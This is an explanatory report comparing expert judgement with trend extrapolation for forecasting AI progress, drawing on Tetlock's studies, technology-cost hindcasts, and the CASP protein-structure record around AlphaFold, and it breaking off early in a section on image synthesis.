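# Predicting the rate of AI progress: expert intuition and trend extrapolation compared

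## Expert judgement and trend extrapolation as ways to forecast

A forecast of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is a prediction of how capable AI systems will be at some later date, or of when they will first manage a given task. People have made such forecasts since AI research began at the Dartmouth conference in the 1950s, whose attendees answered a poll about AI progress. The accuracy of these forecasts drew more scrutiny around 2020, when AI systems started to predict the shapes of proteins, make pictures from written descriptions and write working computer code. Each of these advances surprised people who followed the field closely. This raises the question of whether someone with no special insight would have been less surprised if they had simply extended the trend in earlier results.

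*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) divides forecasting techniques into judgemental and statistical ones. In a judgemental forecast, or expert intuition, a person weighs what they know without a fixed formula. Surveys, interviews, prediction markets and forecasting tournaments are ways to collect such judgements. Trend extrapolation, the most common statistical technique, means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it.

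The best-known successful extrapolation in AI is a chess forecast. In 1995, in the first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this an exception among AI forecasts, most of which had done badly. They suspect that the target made the difference, since chess ratings use a scale that everybody accepts and "human-level intelligence", the usual target, has no such scale.

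Even in the chess case, a person had to decide what to measure, how far back to start and which curve to draw. No formula determines those choices, so nearly every extrapolation involves some judgement.

### What there is to forecast

Most forecasts about AI predict a benchmark score at a given date, the date of a milestone, or a growth rate. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, so a forecast might be "the best system will answer 50% of these questions by next June". A milestone forecast estimates the year in which AI will reach a specified achievement. Growth forecasts cover quantities such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or the length of task that a system can complete, and forecasters often express the growth rate as a doubling time.

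Given a curve, one can convert any of these into the others, but people who answer from intuition don't reliably manage the conversion. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers. They asked either for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, or for the probability that it would have happened within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the wording shifted the answers to every prediction question in the survey. Nobody knew which wording produced better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

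### One short series and four curves

Extrapolation has a similar problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that the best system scores 4%, 8% and 15% on a benchmark in three successive years. A straight line assumes that the score gains the same number of points each year, while an exponential assumes that it grows by the same percentage. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out like an exponential, then slows and flattens as it nears a ceiling. All the curves in the table below pass within one percentage point of all three scores.

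| Curve | Year 4 | Year 6 | First year above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20% | 31% | Year 17 |
| Exponential | 29% | 110% | Year 6 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 27% | 61% | Year 9 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 50% | 24% | 41% | Never |

The exponential can be ruled out here because it eventually predicts scores above 100%, though it might be the right choice for a quantity without a ceiling, such as training compute. Choosing between the two S-curves is harder, because the height of the ceiling has almost no effect on the early part of the curve. A forecaster who wants to predict when scores will reach 90% therefore cannot estimate the ceiling from early data and has to get it from another source. A ceiling of 100% seems safe for a test, but even a perfect system will score lower if the answer key contains mistakes.

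No single curve has proved best for other technologies either. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting (2024)*, a review of extrapolation methods, reports that Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law (the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) to data from 1970 to 2014. All the transistor counts for 2014 to 2018 fell inside their prediction intervals. In another study it reviews, Moore's law and logistic curves both did worse than a Lotka–Volterra model, a set of equations that biologists first used for interacting populations.

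### How to measure surprise

In this report, a surprise is an outcome that an earlier forecast gave a low probability, whether it comes sooner or later than expected. The everyday meaning of the word is too vague for comparing forecasting methods.

For a yes-or-no question, the measure of surprise is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An event forecast at 5% is a surprise if it happens, while neither outcome is a surprise when the forecast was 50%. For a score or a date, a forecaster can give a distribution, and the measure is the percentile at which the outcome landed. If the forecast for a benchmark score had a median of 40% and a 95th percentile of 55%, a result of 60% is a surprise on the high side. A result below the 5th percentile would be just as much of a surprise. Over many forecasts, a good forecaster's outcomes should spread evenly, with about a tenth in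 each tenth of the distribution.

Often the only forecast available is a predicted date, which changes as news comes in. If the date becomes much earlier after an announcement, the announcement presumably surprised people. This is the weakest of the measures, because a forecast should change in response to news. Dates also move later when nobody has made a mistake. If an event is equally likely in each coming month, its median date moves one month later for every month that passes without the event. A long run of changes in one direction that the forecaster could have foreseen would be evidence of bad forecasting.

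Researchers use scoring rules to compare forecasters over many questions. The most familiar is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% probability scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p.

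Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 10% chance. If one happens, her average score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09, which is very good. She was well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities matched how often the events happened, even though one of them badly surprised her. If three happen, her average is (3 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.25, no better than if she had answered 50% every time. We can therefore learn little about a forecaster from a single surprise, and even less if somebody picked it out afterwards because it was surprising, which is more or less how protein folding, image generation and code generation became the standard examples.

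### The Metaculus tally

Metaculus' 2022 essay *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* is an early attempt to check the standard examples against recorded forecasts. Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast events and a "community prediction" combines their answers. The essay starts from a tweet in which Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, listed problems that had until recently seemed very hard for AI. For each one, it gives the community's prediction and a verdict. It also adds some problems that AI had not yet solved.

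| Field | Surprise? | Grounds for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Protein folding | No | The community already thought a breakthrough by 2031 almost certain |
| Image generation | Kinda | The predicted date on a loosely related question was moving closer |
| StarCraft | Yes | An AI beat a professional player about six months before the predicted date |
| Poker with three or more players | No | The community's probability had been near the middle of the range |
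| Winograd schemas (a test of language understanding) | No | The competitions never took place, but scores on a similar test had risen |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* (an Atari game) | Don't know yet, but probably not | The predicted date had passed some two and a half years earlier |
| Physical activity | Don't know yet | Questions still open |
| Academic tests | Don't know yet | Questions still open |
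| Programming | Yes | The community expected it soon, and it came sooner |

The essayist measured surprise by whether the "predicted date got closer to present", and called this "extremely simplistic". In practice the measure varies from row to row. The poker verdict rests on a probability and the StarCraft verdict on a date. The protein verdict rests on how close AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, had come to the threshold, which left little room for surprise, though an earlier question might have detected one. No question asked directly about image generation, so the essayist used one about whether the manga magazine *Shonen Jump* would publish work credited to an AI, which depends on the magazine at least as much as on the technology.

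To the essayist's credit, the essay includes most of the objections. It had no preset threshold for "surprise" and no pre-registered method, and many of the questions fitted the milestones poorly, so the essayist warns readers not to compute a rate from the number of yeses. The most damaging admission seems to be that nobody kept a tally of milestones that came late, since a well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised by lateness about as often as by earliness. *Montezuma's Revenge* is the obvious example. The community had expected an AI to master the game by a date that then passed, but the table's entry is "probably not". It could be a yes if the definition of surprise included slow progress as well as fast.

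The essay shows that forecasters on a public platform were sometimes too slow, particularly on StarCraft and programming. It doesn't test whether a fitted line would have been faster. Comparisons of judgement with a mechanical rule have to come from other fields.

### Experts against simple rules in politics

The most famous comparison comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over almost twenty years he collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved forecasting. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that the experts usually saw three possible outcomes and rated the likelihood of each. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or growth might fall below 1.75%, above 3.25%, or in between.

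Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner summarised the results in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple algorithms that always predicted more of the same. Style of thinking mattered more than credentials. Experts who applied one big idea to everything, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, did worse than random guessing. Foxes, who drew on many sources and hedged their claims, beat guessing and sometimes beat the extrapolation algorithms, though not by much, and formal statistical models beat everyone.

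In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and the three answer options excluded anything absurd, which made random guessing look better. Caplan argues that the experts would have looked better if some of the questions had been easy. This seems right about the comparison with guessing, but it does less to defend the experts in the comparison with extrapolation, which Collins considers the proper baseline and where they still did worse.

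In politics, "more of the same" usually means that the government stays in office and growth stays where it was. For an AI benchmark, it could mean that next year's *score* will equal this year's, or that next year's *gain* will. The first would have been a very poor forecast for most of the past decade. Tetlock's result supports simple rules over unaided experts in a domain where things mostly stay the same, but it doesn't show which simple rule to use in a changing field like AI.

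People can forecast better than they do with unaided judgement. A later tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ranked teams by cumulative Brier scores on more than 200 questions about world events. The Good Judgment Project won. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that its best algorithms for combining many people's forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts.

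### Underestimating exponential growth

Psychologists have also found that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, which would bias forecasts of AI progress downward. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of a series that grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year and asked them for its value in the tenth year. The correct answer was about 22,000, but 90% of the subjects gave less than half of that.

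*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes the errors people make in extrapolating exponential growth with a simple model. People do continue the series as an exponential, but with far too small an exponent, typically below a fifth of the true one. If a quantity doubles every year, a forecast with one fifth of the true exponent has it growing by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%, a year. After five years the real quantity has grown 32-fold, while the forecast has only doubled. Showing people more of the series didn't improve their extrapolations.

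How exponential growth is presented greatly affects how well people extrapolate it. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people did considerably better when they saw a decreasing series instead of an increasing one. *Intuition and exponential growth* asked people during the Covid-19 pandemic to project an epidemic. One group was told that cases grew by 26% a day, and its median answer was 15,000, when the right answer was about 999,000. Another group was told that cases doubled every three days, which is practically the same rate, and its median answer was 256,000. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, subjects who saw the data on a logarithmic scale, where an exponential is a straight line, came close to the right answer.

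None of these subjects were AI researchers, who look at logarithmic plots all the time, so the experiments can't show that AI experts underestimate growth. But they suggest why an expert who reasons from impressions ("last year's model was a bit better than the one before") might underestimate the rate of progress, and why the same expert might not when looking at a log plot.

### Hindcasts of technology costs

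The strongest evidence for trend extrapolation comes from the costs of ordinary industrial products. Hindcasting tests a formula by applying it to data up to some past year, then comparing its forecasts with what followed.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using between 10 and 39 years of data for each. The two most important formulas are a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production, so that each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by a fixed percentage. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy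 and colleagues dropped it. This is the usual symptom of overfitting, where a formula is flexible enough to fit the noise in past data as well as the trend.

Time predicts cost nearly as well as cumulative production does because production tends to grow exponentially. If cost falls at a rate m per year and cumulative production grows at a rate g, time and production can stand in for each other, and Wright's exponent is m/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) repeated the comparison with better error estimates and again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction. AI forecasters face a similar choice between extrapolating from time and from training compute, and the two methods will probably be hard to tell apart for as long as compute grows steadily.

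Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant μ (the drift) plus a random shock with standard deviation K (the yearly volatility). The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ and extends that slope τ years ahead.

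The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. Future shocks pile up, one a year, and contribute K²τ to the variance of the error. The slope is also slightly off: an average of m noisy changes has variance K²/m, and since the forecaster multiplies the slope by τ, its error contributes K²τ²/m. Together:

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

For example, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 (a fall of about 10% a year) and K = 0.15 for solar panels, from m = 33 yearly changes. Ten years ahead, the expected change in log cost is −1.0, so the central forecast is e⁻¹, or 37% of today's cost. The variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/33) = 0.29, which gives a standard deviation of 0.54. The range within two standard deviations is 12% to 109% of today's cost, so even one of the steadiest trends in technology leaves some chance of no progress in a decade.

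If the same forecast is based on only five yearly changes, its variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/5) = 0.68, and the range widens to between 7% and 190%. When τ exceeds m, meaning the forecast looks further ahead than the record reaches back, uncertainty about the slope adds more to the variance than future random changes do. These figures assume that K is known. If the forecaster has to estimate it from the same data, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance, grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). That factor is 2 for m = 5, and the expected error has no finite value when m is 3 or less.

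Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 hindcasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. The errors grew with τ much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Their correction for this changes the ten-year range for solar panels to roughly 9% to 158%. Using more historical data always improved the forecasts, and technologies that improved faster were also more erratic.

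Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no significant fall, among them crude oil and nuclear electricity. This suited their purpose of studying improving technologies, but a forecaster in 1970 wouldn't have known which ones to remove.

They recommend using such formulas alongside experts rather than in place of them, though they note that expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) also reports, from retrospective reviews, that experts are often inaccurate and often seriously overconfident.

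Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested the two methods against each other in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, which compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with observed costs in 2019. Forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws had medians closer to the observed costs than the experts' forecasts did, and their ranges included those costs more often. But both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology, probably because policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, cautioned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the technologies are correlated and that the study covers a particular period. The results are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent tests would be.

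### Why AI may be different

Grace and colleagues cite Tetlock as well as Farmer and Lafond when they ask whether AI researchers can foresee AI progress. Tetlock's result counts against the experts, but the regularity of long-run trends gives some hope, since experts could use it in their forecasts. Both inferences assume that a finding from one field holds in another.

Measurement is the biggest obstacle to extrapolating AI progress. A thirty-year cost series for energy is possible because a kilowatt-hour was the same thing in 1980 as in 2010. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates one system from another. That leaves m in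 Farmer and Lafond's formula at one or two, which is too small to give a usable error bar. Researchers can combine several benchmarks into one index, or measure something with no ceiling, such as the length of task a system can complete, but the trend then depends on how they construct the measure. A percentage score also needs a different kind of curve from a cost, which can keep falling by a tenth a year for a very long time.

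Some trends continue partly because companies plan to continue them. The semiconductor industry adopted Moore's law for its official roadmap, so companies were working to maintain the trend that forecasters were extrapolating. Growth in training compute likewise depends on how much companies decide to spend, and the boards of a few companies could end it.

AI researchers may have an advantage over the experts Tetlock studied, who mostly watched events from outside. An AI researcher may know of results months before publication. This may help a lot in predicting next year's benchmark scores but very little in predicting the next decade. There is little track record to settle this because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, few forecasts about advanced AI have reached their target dates.

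Finally, the cost hindcasts cover smooth quantities averaged over whole industries, while the famous surprises in AI were single systems that did something new. Grace and colleagues also distinguish between the two, describing individual breakthroughs as unpredictable even where long-run progress is regular. Extrapolating from past scores can therefore predict progress well in an average year but may miss the jump when somebody finds a better method.

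## Protein structure prediction: forecasts and the CASP record

Protein structure prediction has the best records of the three standard examples. Researchers have run the same kind of blind test every two years since 1994, which gives a series of scores to extrapolate. At least one specialist also wrote down what he expected before the largest jump.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which strongly affects what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the amino acid sequence from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment, such as by X-raying a crystal of the protein, can take years and sometimes fails. Since the sequence determines the shape, a computer should in principle be able to predict it from the sequence, and researchers had been trying to make this work for half a century.

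### A blind test on a common scale

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but this progress did not appear in practical use. Some groups may have "predicted" structures they already knew, according to Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists therefore set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have solved but not released, or are about to solve, and give the competing teams only the sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to return their structures and automatic servers have 72 hours, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. Independent assessors then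 compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made each prediction.

A target is much easier to predict if a related protein already has a known structure, because a team can use that structure as a template. Proteins with no detectable relative of known structure make up the hardest class, "free modelling".

The main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and compare the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. They calculate the percentage of these atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), then average the four percentages. Lupas and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that a score of about 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are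 increasingly right too. A score of 100 is very unlikely because the experiments also contain errors. Kryshtafovych and colleagues estimate from earlier rounds that the practical limit is about 90.

### Scores from 2006 to 2020

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold and came first on the hardest targets. It returned in 2020 with a redesigned system, AlphaFold 2.

| Round | Best team, hardest targets | Best model from any team, hardest targets | Best team, all targets |
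|---|---|---|---|
| CASP7–CASP10 (2006–2012) | Roughly flat | – | – |
| CASP11 (2014) | Barely higher | – | – |
| CASP12 (2016) | About 40 | 52.9 | – |
| CASP13 (2018) | About 58 (AlphaFold) | 65.7 | – |
| CASP14 (2020) | 87.0 (AlphaFold 2) | About 85 | 92.4 (AlphaFold 2) |

The early rows have no numbers because their usual source is a chart that doesn't list them. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) reproduces that chart from DeepMind, and Our World in Data (2022) had to measure the points with software to get a data series.

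The two AlphaFold 2 figures come from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020), and people often mix them up. The 92.4 is a median over all targets, including those with templates, so it isn't comparable with the 58 from 2018. The third column uses the best model submitted by any team for each target, which normally gives a higher figure than a single team's score. Its last entry is lower than AlphaFold 2's median because Kryshtafovych and colleagues read it from the difficult end of a trend line, which a few unusual targets pull down.

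### What the specialists expected

Mohammed AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) is a good record of what a specialist thought between AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2. AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who had entered his own system, found that AlphaFold's gain on the hardest targets in one round was about 1.8 times the average gain from CASP10 to CASP12, which he called roughly "two CASPs in one". The second-placed team, the Zhang group, had improved by almost exactly the average amount. He pointed out that the gain from CASP11 to CASP12 had been about as large as AlphaFold's but had made few if any headlines, which is a reason not to treat headlines as evidence of surprise.

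He then extended the trend with AlphaFold included. It reached an average of about 85 after two more rounds, in 2022, when he thought one could call prediction of the overall fold solved. But he saw no real reason to believe the trend would continue without new ideas. He suspected that people had left the conference a bit too optimistic, since DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event. On a stricter version of GDT, which halves all four distances, the trend was still good but much further from a solution.

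AlQuraishi returned to his forecasts after CASP14, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). In 2018 he had privately expected that most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, he guessed that its median score was about 80. A few days later he learned it was 92.4. He wrote that he had never thought he would see science move so fast. Some readers credited him with predicting the result, but he told them he hadn't.

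His trend line did much better than his private judgement. It projected a score of 85 on the hardest targets in 2022, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020, so the line was one round late. His judgement about the fine details was late by most of a decade. The comparison is somewhat unreliable, because he wrote down the private forecast only after he knew it was wrong. He had thought the last gains in accuracy so difficult that he might have called them impossible without simulating the physics of the atoms. The CASP organisers had made a similar assumption. In 2008 they added a category for refining rough models because they expected statistical methods to reach a limit beyond which physics-based methods would be needed. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that this assumption was probably incorrect.

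No one else close to the contest seems to have expected AlphaFold 2's results either. Lupas and colleagues, who were among the CASP14 assessors, write that no one was prepared for them. The assessors saw the predictions in August 2020 under an anonymous group number, and one of them, Nick Grishin, remarked that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas's group then offered a test on which nobody could cheat, a membrane protein whose structure they had failed to solve for almost ten years. With AlphaFold 2's models they solved it readily. The organisers concluded that the results amounted to a solution of the classical protein folding problem, at least for single proteins.

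### The Metaculus question

Metaculus asked whether a breakthrough in protein structure prediction, with the threshold set at a GDT of 90, would come before 2031. The known forecasts on this question were made after AlphaFold 2, and the page for Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) lists the breakthrough question at 99%. The essay that tallied AI milestones for Metaculus doesn't give forecasts from before and after each CASP round, so we can't tell whether AlphaFold surprised the community.

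The essay's "no" for protein folding means very little because the forecasters already knew that a system had scored 87. They took that score into account in their answers, so only a failure could have surprised them.

The distant deadline makes the question even less sensitive. AlQuraishi expected in 2018 that most targets would pass 90 by the late 2020s. He could have answered "probably yes" to a question about 2031 and been right while missing the date by about eight years. To detect an error like his, Metaculus would have had to ask in which CASP round the best median would first pass 90. It would also have had to specify the targets, because AlphaFold 2's median was above 90 across all targets but below 90 on the hardest ones.

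In the one clear surprise about proteins on Metaculus, forecasters expected a success that didn't happen. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether an Alphabet company, such as DeepMind, would win the general category at CASP15 the next year. The 127 forecasters put the chance at 90%, but no Alphabet company won, giving a Brier score of 0.81. Winning depends on a company's decision to enter as well as on its technology, so the result is weak evidence of how well they judged the science.

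### Fitting a line to the scores

A mechanical forecast can start from the best team's latest score on the hardest targets and add the average recent gain for each future round. *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, a blog post by automatic-ally (2018), puts that score at 40 in 2016 and about 58 in 2018, a gain of about 18 points. If that was 1.8 times the earlier average, as AlQuraishi estimated, the average gain from 2012 to 2016 was about 10 points a round.

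| Rule | Forecast for 2018 | Forecast for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No change after 2016 | 40 (18 too low) | 40 (47 too low) |
| Average gain of 2012–2016, 10 a round | 50 (8 too low) | 60 (27 too low) |
| Average gain of 2012–2018, about 13 a round | – | 71 (16 too low) |
| Same gain as in 2018, 18 points | – | 76 (11 too low) |
| Gain grows by a factor of 1.8 again | – | 90 (3 too high) |
| **AlphaFold's actual score** | **58** | **87** |

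These numbers are accurate only to within a few points, because they come from rounded readings and treat AlQuraishi's averages and DeepMind's medians as one series. The proteins also differ in difficulty from round to round, but the organisers found the 2020 set harder than the previous few, so easy targets don't explain the jump.

The first two rows differ only in where the forecaster starts. A forecaster who used the whole record since 2006 would have seen mostly stagnation and drawn a much flatter line than one who started in 2012. AlQuraishi's choice to start at CASP10 was a judgement about which part of the record was relevant, and he warned readers to take it "with a mountainful of salt".

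The extrapolation in the second row was, however, a very good forecast for the academic field, though it missed DeepMind, a newcomer that worked differently. It gives 50 for 2018, about where the second-placed team finished. It gives 60 for 2020, when the next best predictions after AlphaFold 2 scored about 62 on the hardest proteins, based on a news report carried by Madan that put them 25 points below AlphaFold 2's median of 87. AlQuraishi also thought the 2020 runner-up was about where he had expected the field to be. This comparison slightly overstates the extrapolation's accuracy, because by 2020 the other teams had been able to copy ideas from the first AlphaFold.

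Adding the 2018 result closes about half of the gap, depending on how one uses it. The blogger observed that only about two more steps of the same size would fit below 100. Extrapolating from that step gives the fourth row of the table, the closest of the straight-line forecasts. CASP's own series gives a smaller miss. Its scores for the best models from all teams rose from 52.9 to 65.7, and another gain of that size would have brought them to 78.5 in 2020, compared with an actual score of about 85.

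Only the last row reaches AlphaFold 2's level, and it would have been hard to defend in 2018. It requires progress to have sped up by a factor of 1.8 and to do so again. But that factor comes from comparing AlphaFold's gain in 2018 with the average of two very different rounds, a gain of perhaps 2 points in 2014 and one of about 18 in 2016. Compared with 2016 alone, progress in 2018 hadn't accelerated. Two fast rounds in a row were good evidence that the stagnation was over and justified a forecast in the seventies, but they gave no good reason to expect the third round to be faster still.

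A careful forecaster would have put a wide range around any of these lines. From gains of 2, 18 and 18 points, Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives the forecast in the third row a standard deviation of about 11 points. The actual score of 87 was about one and a half standard deviations above that forecast, which is high but not very surprising, though a standard deviation estimated from only three gains is unreliable.

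### Whether other measures gave earlier warning

The 2020 results were hard to predict from earlier CASP scores, and the best candidate for an earlier sign is progress in contact prediction. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together, so researchers can compare many related sequences to estimate which pairs touch, then use those contacts to constrain the shape. From around 2010, better statistical methods began to separate true contacts from indirect correlations. Deep neural networks then improved the predictions greatly.

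In CASP's separate assessment of contact prediction, the share of the best team's predicted contacts that were correct rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. The gain in 2016 wasn't limited to one laboratory, since 26 methods beat the best method of 2014. Structures built from templates also improved more between 2014 and 2016 than in the ten years before. A forecaster who knew these 2016 results had good reason to predict that the faster progress would continue through 2018.

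The same indicator, contact precision, would have been misleading for 2020. It showed no noticeable increase between 2018 and 2020, while the accuracy of predicted structures made its largest jump on record. The likely reason is that DeepMind changed its method. The first AlphaFold used a neural network to predict distances between amino acids, then a separate procedure to turn those distances into a shape. AlphaFold 2 worked directly on the related sequences, and DeepMind trained the whole system together to get the final structure right, so the accuracy of an intermediate step was a poor guide to the accuracy of the result.

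Sequence data had a similar history. AlQuraishi noticed that even methods unchanged since CASP12 did better in 2018, apparently because the databases of related sequences had grown. But AlphaFold 2 did almost as well on proteins with few known relatives as on those with many, so more sequences can't explain much of its lead. The supply of solved structures, from which the systems learn, wasn't growing any faster than before.

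There is less evidence about compute. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement came from a few simple ideas and half from sophisticated engineering. He thought DeepMind had found the ideas because it had the staff and machines to try many quickly. That is a sensible reason to expect more from a large company than from a university group, but he gave no compute figures to plot against the scores.

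Specialists had some warning of the 2018 result. A few weeks before it became public, Jinbo Xu, an academic competitor, posted a paper on a method that, like AlphaFold, predicted distances instead of contacts, and some in the field thought he would win. AlQuraishi believed that combining Xu's method with the Zhang group's might have rivalled AlphaFold, perhaps by CASP14, but the teams worked in secret between rounds and never did so. He describes no comparable warning of AlphaFold 2.

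### The parts still unsolved after 2020

Later rounds allow another small test of judgement against trend, this time on protein complexes, in which several chains fit together. At CASP14, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found little overall progress on complexes since 2018, so a trend line through those two rounds would have been nearly flat. Yet they called complexes the next barrier likely to fall, because better models of the single chains would help and deep learning had barely begun to work on the surfaces where chains meet. Their forecast held up at CASP15 in 2022, when the score for contacts between chains almost doubled. The specialists beat the trend because they knew a new method was about to spread to a neighbouring problem, which earlier scores for complexes could not have shown.

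The method has been less successful elsewhere. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that predictions of single proteins had stopped improving in CASP16, held in 2024. It attributes this mostly to the predictions already being about as close to the measured structures as the accuracy of the experiments allows. Predictions of complexes improved a little further and probably can still get better. Antibodies bound to their targets remain difficult, and three of eight cases scored poorly, probably because the two partners have no shared evolutionary history for a system to learn from. For drug-like molecules attached to proteins, deep learning does much better than traditional methods but often falls short of experimental accuracy. Results for proteins that switch between several shapes tend to be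 poor unless a template exists.

In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, a retrospective written five years after AlphaFold 2 was published, couteiral argues that one would have expected such a breakthrough to start a long run of further progress, but that it didn't. This seems too harsh a judgement of progress on complexes, and scores for single proteins have no room left to rise. The criticism fits RNA much better. CASP's organisers added RNA structures in 2022, hoping that the methods that had worked for proteins would work for RNA too. In the next round, in 2024, almost all predictions made without a template were still poor, and deep learning did no better than the older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that far fewer RNA structures are available to learn from.

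## Image synthesis: a surprise without an agreed measure

Image synthesis has no equivalent of CASP. Nobody gave every system the same prompts every two years and had independent judges score the pictures, so there is no long series of scores to extend. Very few forecasts were recorded before the breakthrough. The evidence is mainly an automatic score that leaves out half of the ability, two studies of how results improve with model size, and a public bet.

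### From GANs to DALL-E 2

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. A GAN has two neural networks: a generator that turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator that classifies pictures as real or generated. Training improves both until the generated pictures are hard to distinguish from real ones. By 2019 the best GANs made convincing portraits of people who didn't exist. But most GANs could make only one kind of picture and couldn't generate pictures from written instructions.

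OpenAI's DALL-E, announced in January 2021, made pictures of almost anything from a caption. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that this design treats drawing as language modelling. One network converts each training picture into a sequence of codes from a fixed visual vocabulary. A second network takes the caption and predicts the picture's codes one at a time, much as a language model predicts words, and a decoder turns the codes back into pixels. Systems that build a sequence step by step are called autoregressive.

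DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced in April 2022, used diffusion instead. Researchers add noise to pictures and train a network to remove it. The network can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time, guided by the caption, until a new picture remains. Google announced Imagen, another diffusion system, in May and Parti, a large autoregressive one, in June. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion followed before the end of August.

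### Expectations and reactions

Before 2021, people who listed AI's abilities often didn't think of image synthesis. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, reproduces a table from a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng about what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits image generation, programming and mathematics. GANs were already two years old, but their pictures were of little use to the magazine's readers. A forecaster who extrapolated every row of the table would have had no forecast for image synthesis, because fitting a trend to an ability requires measurements of it.

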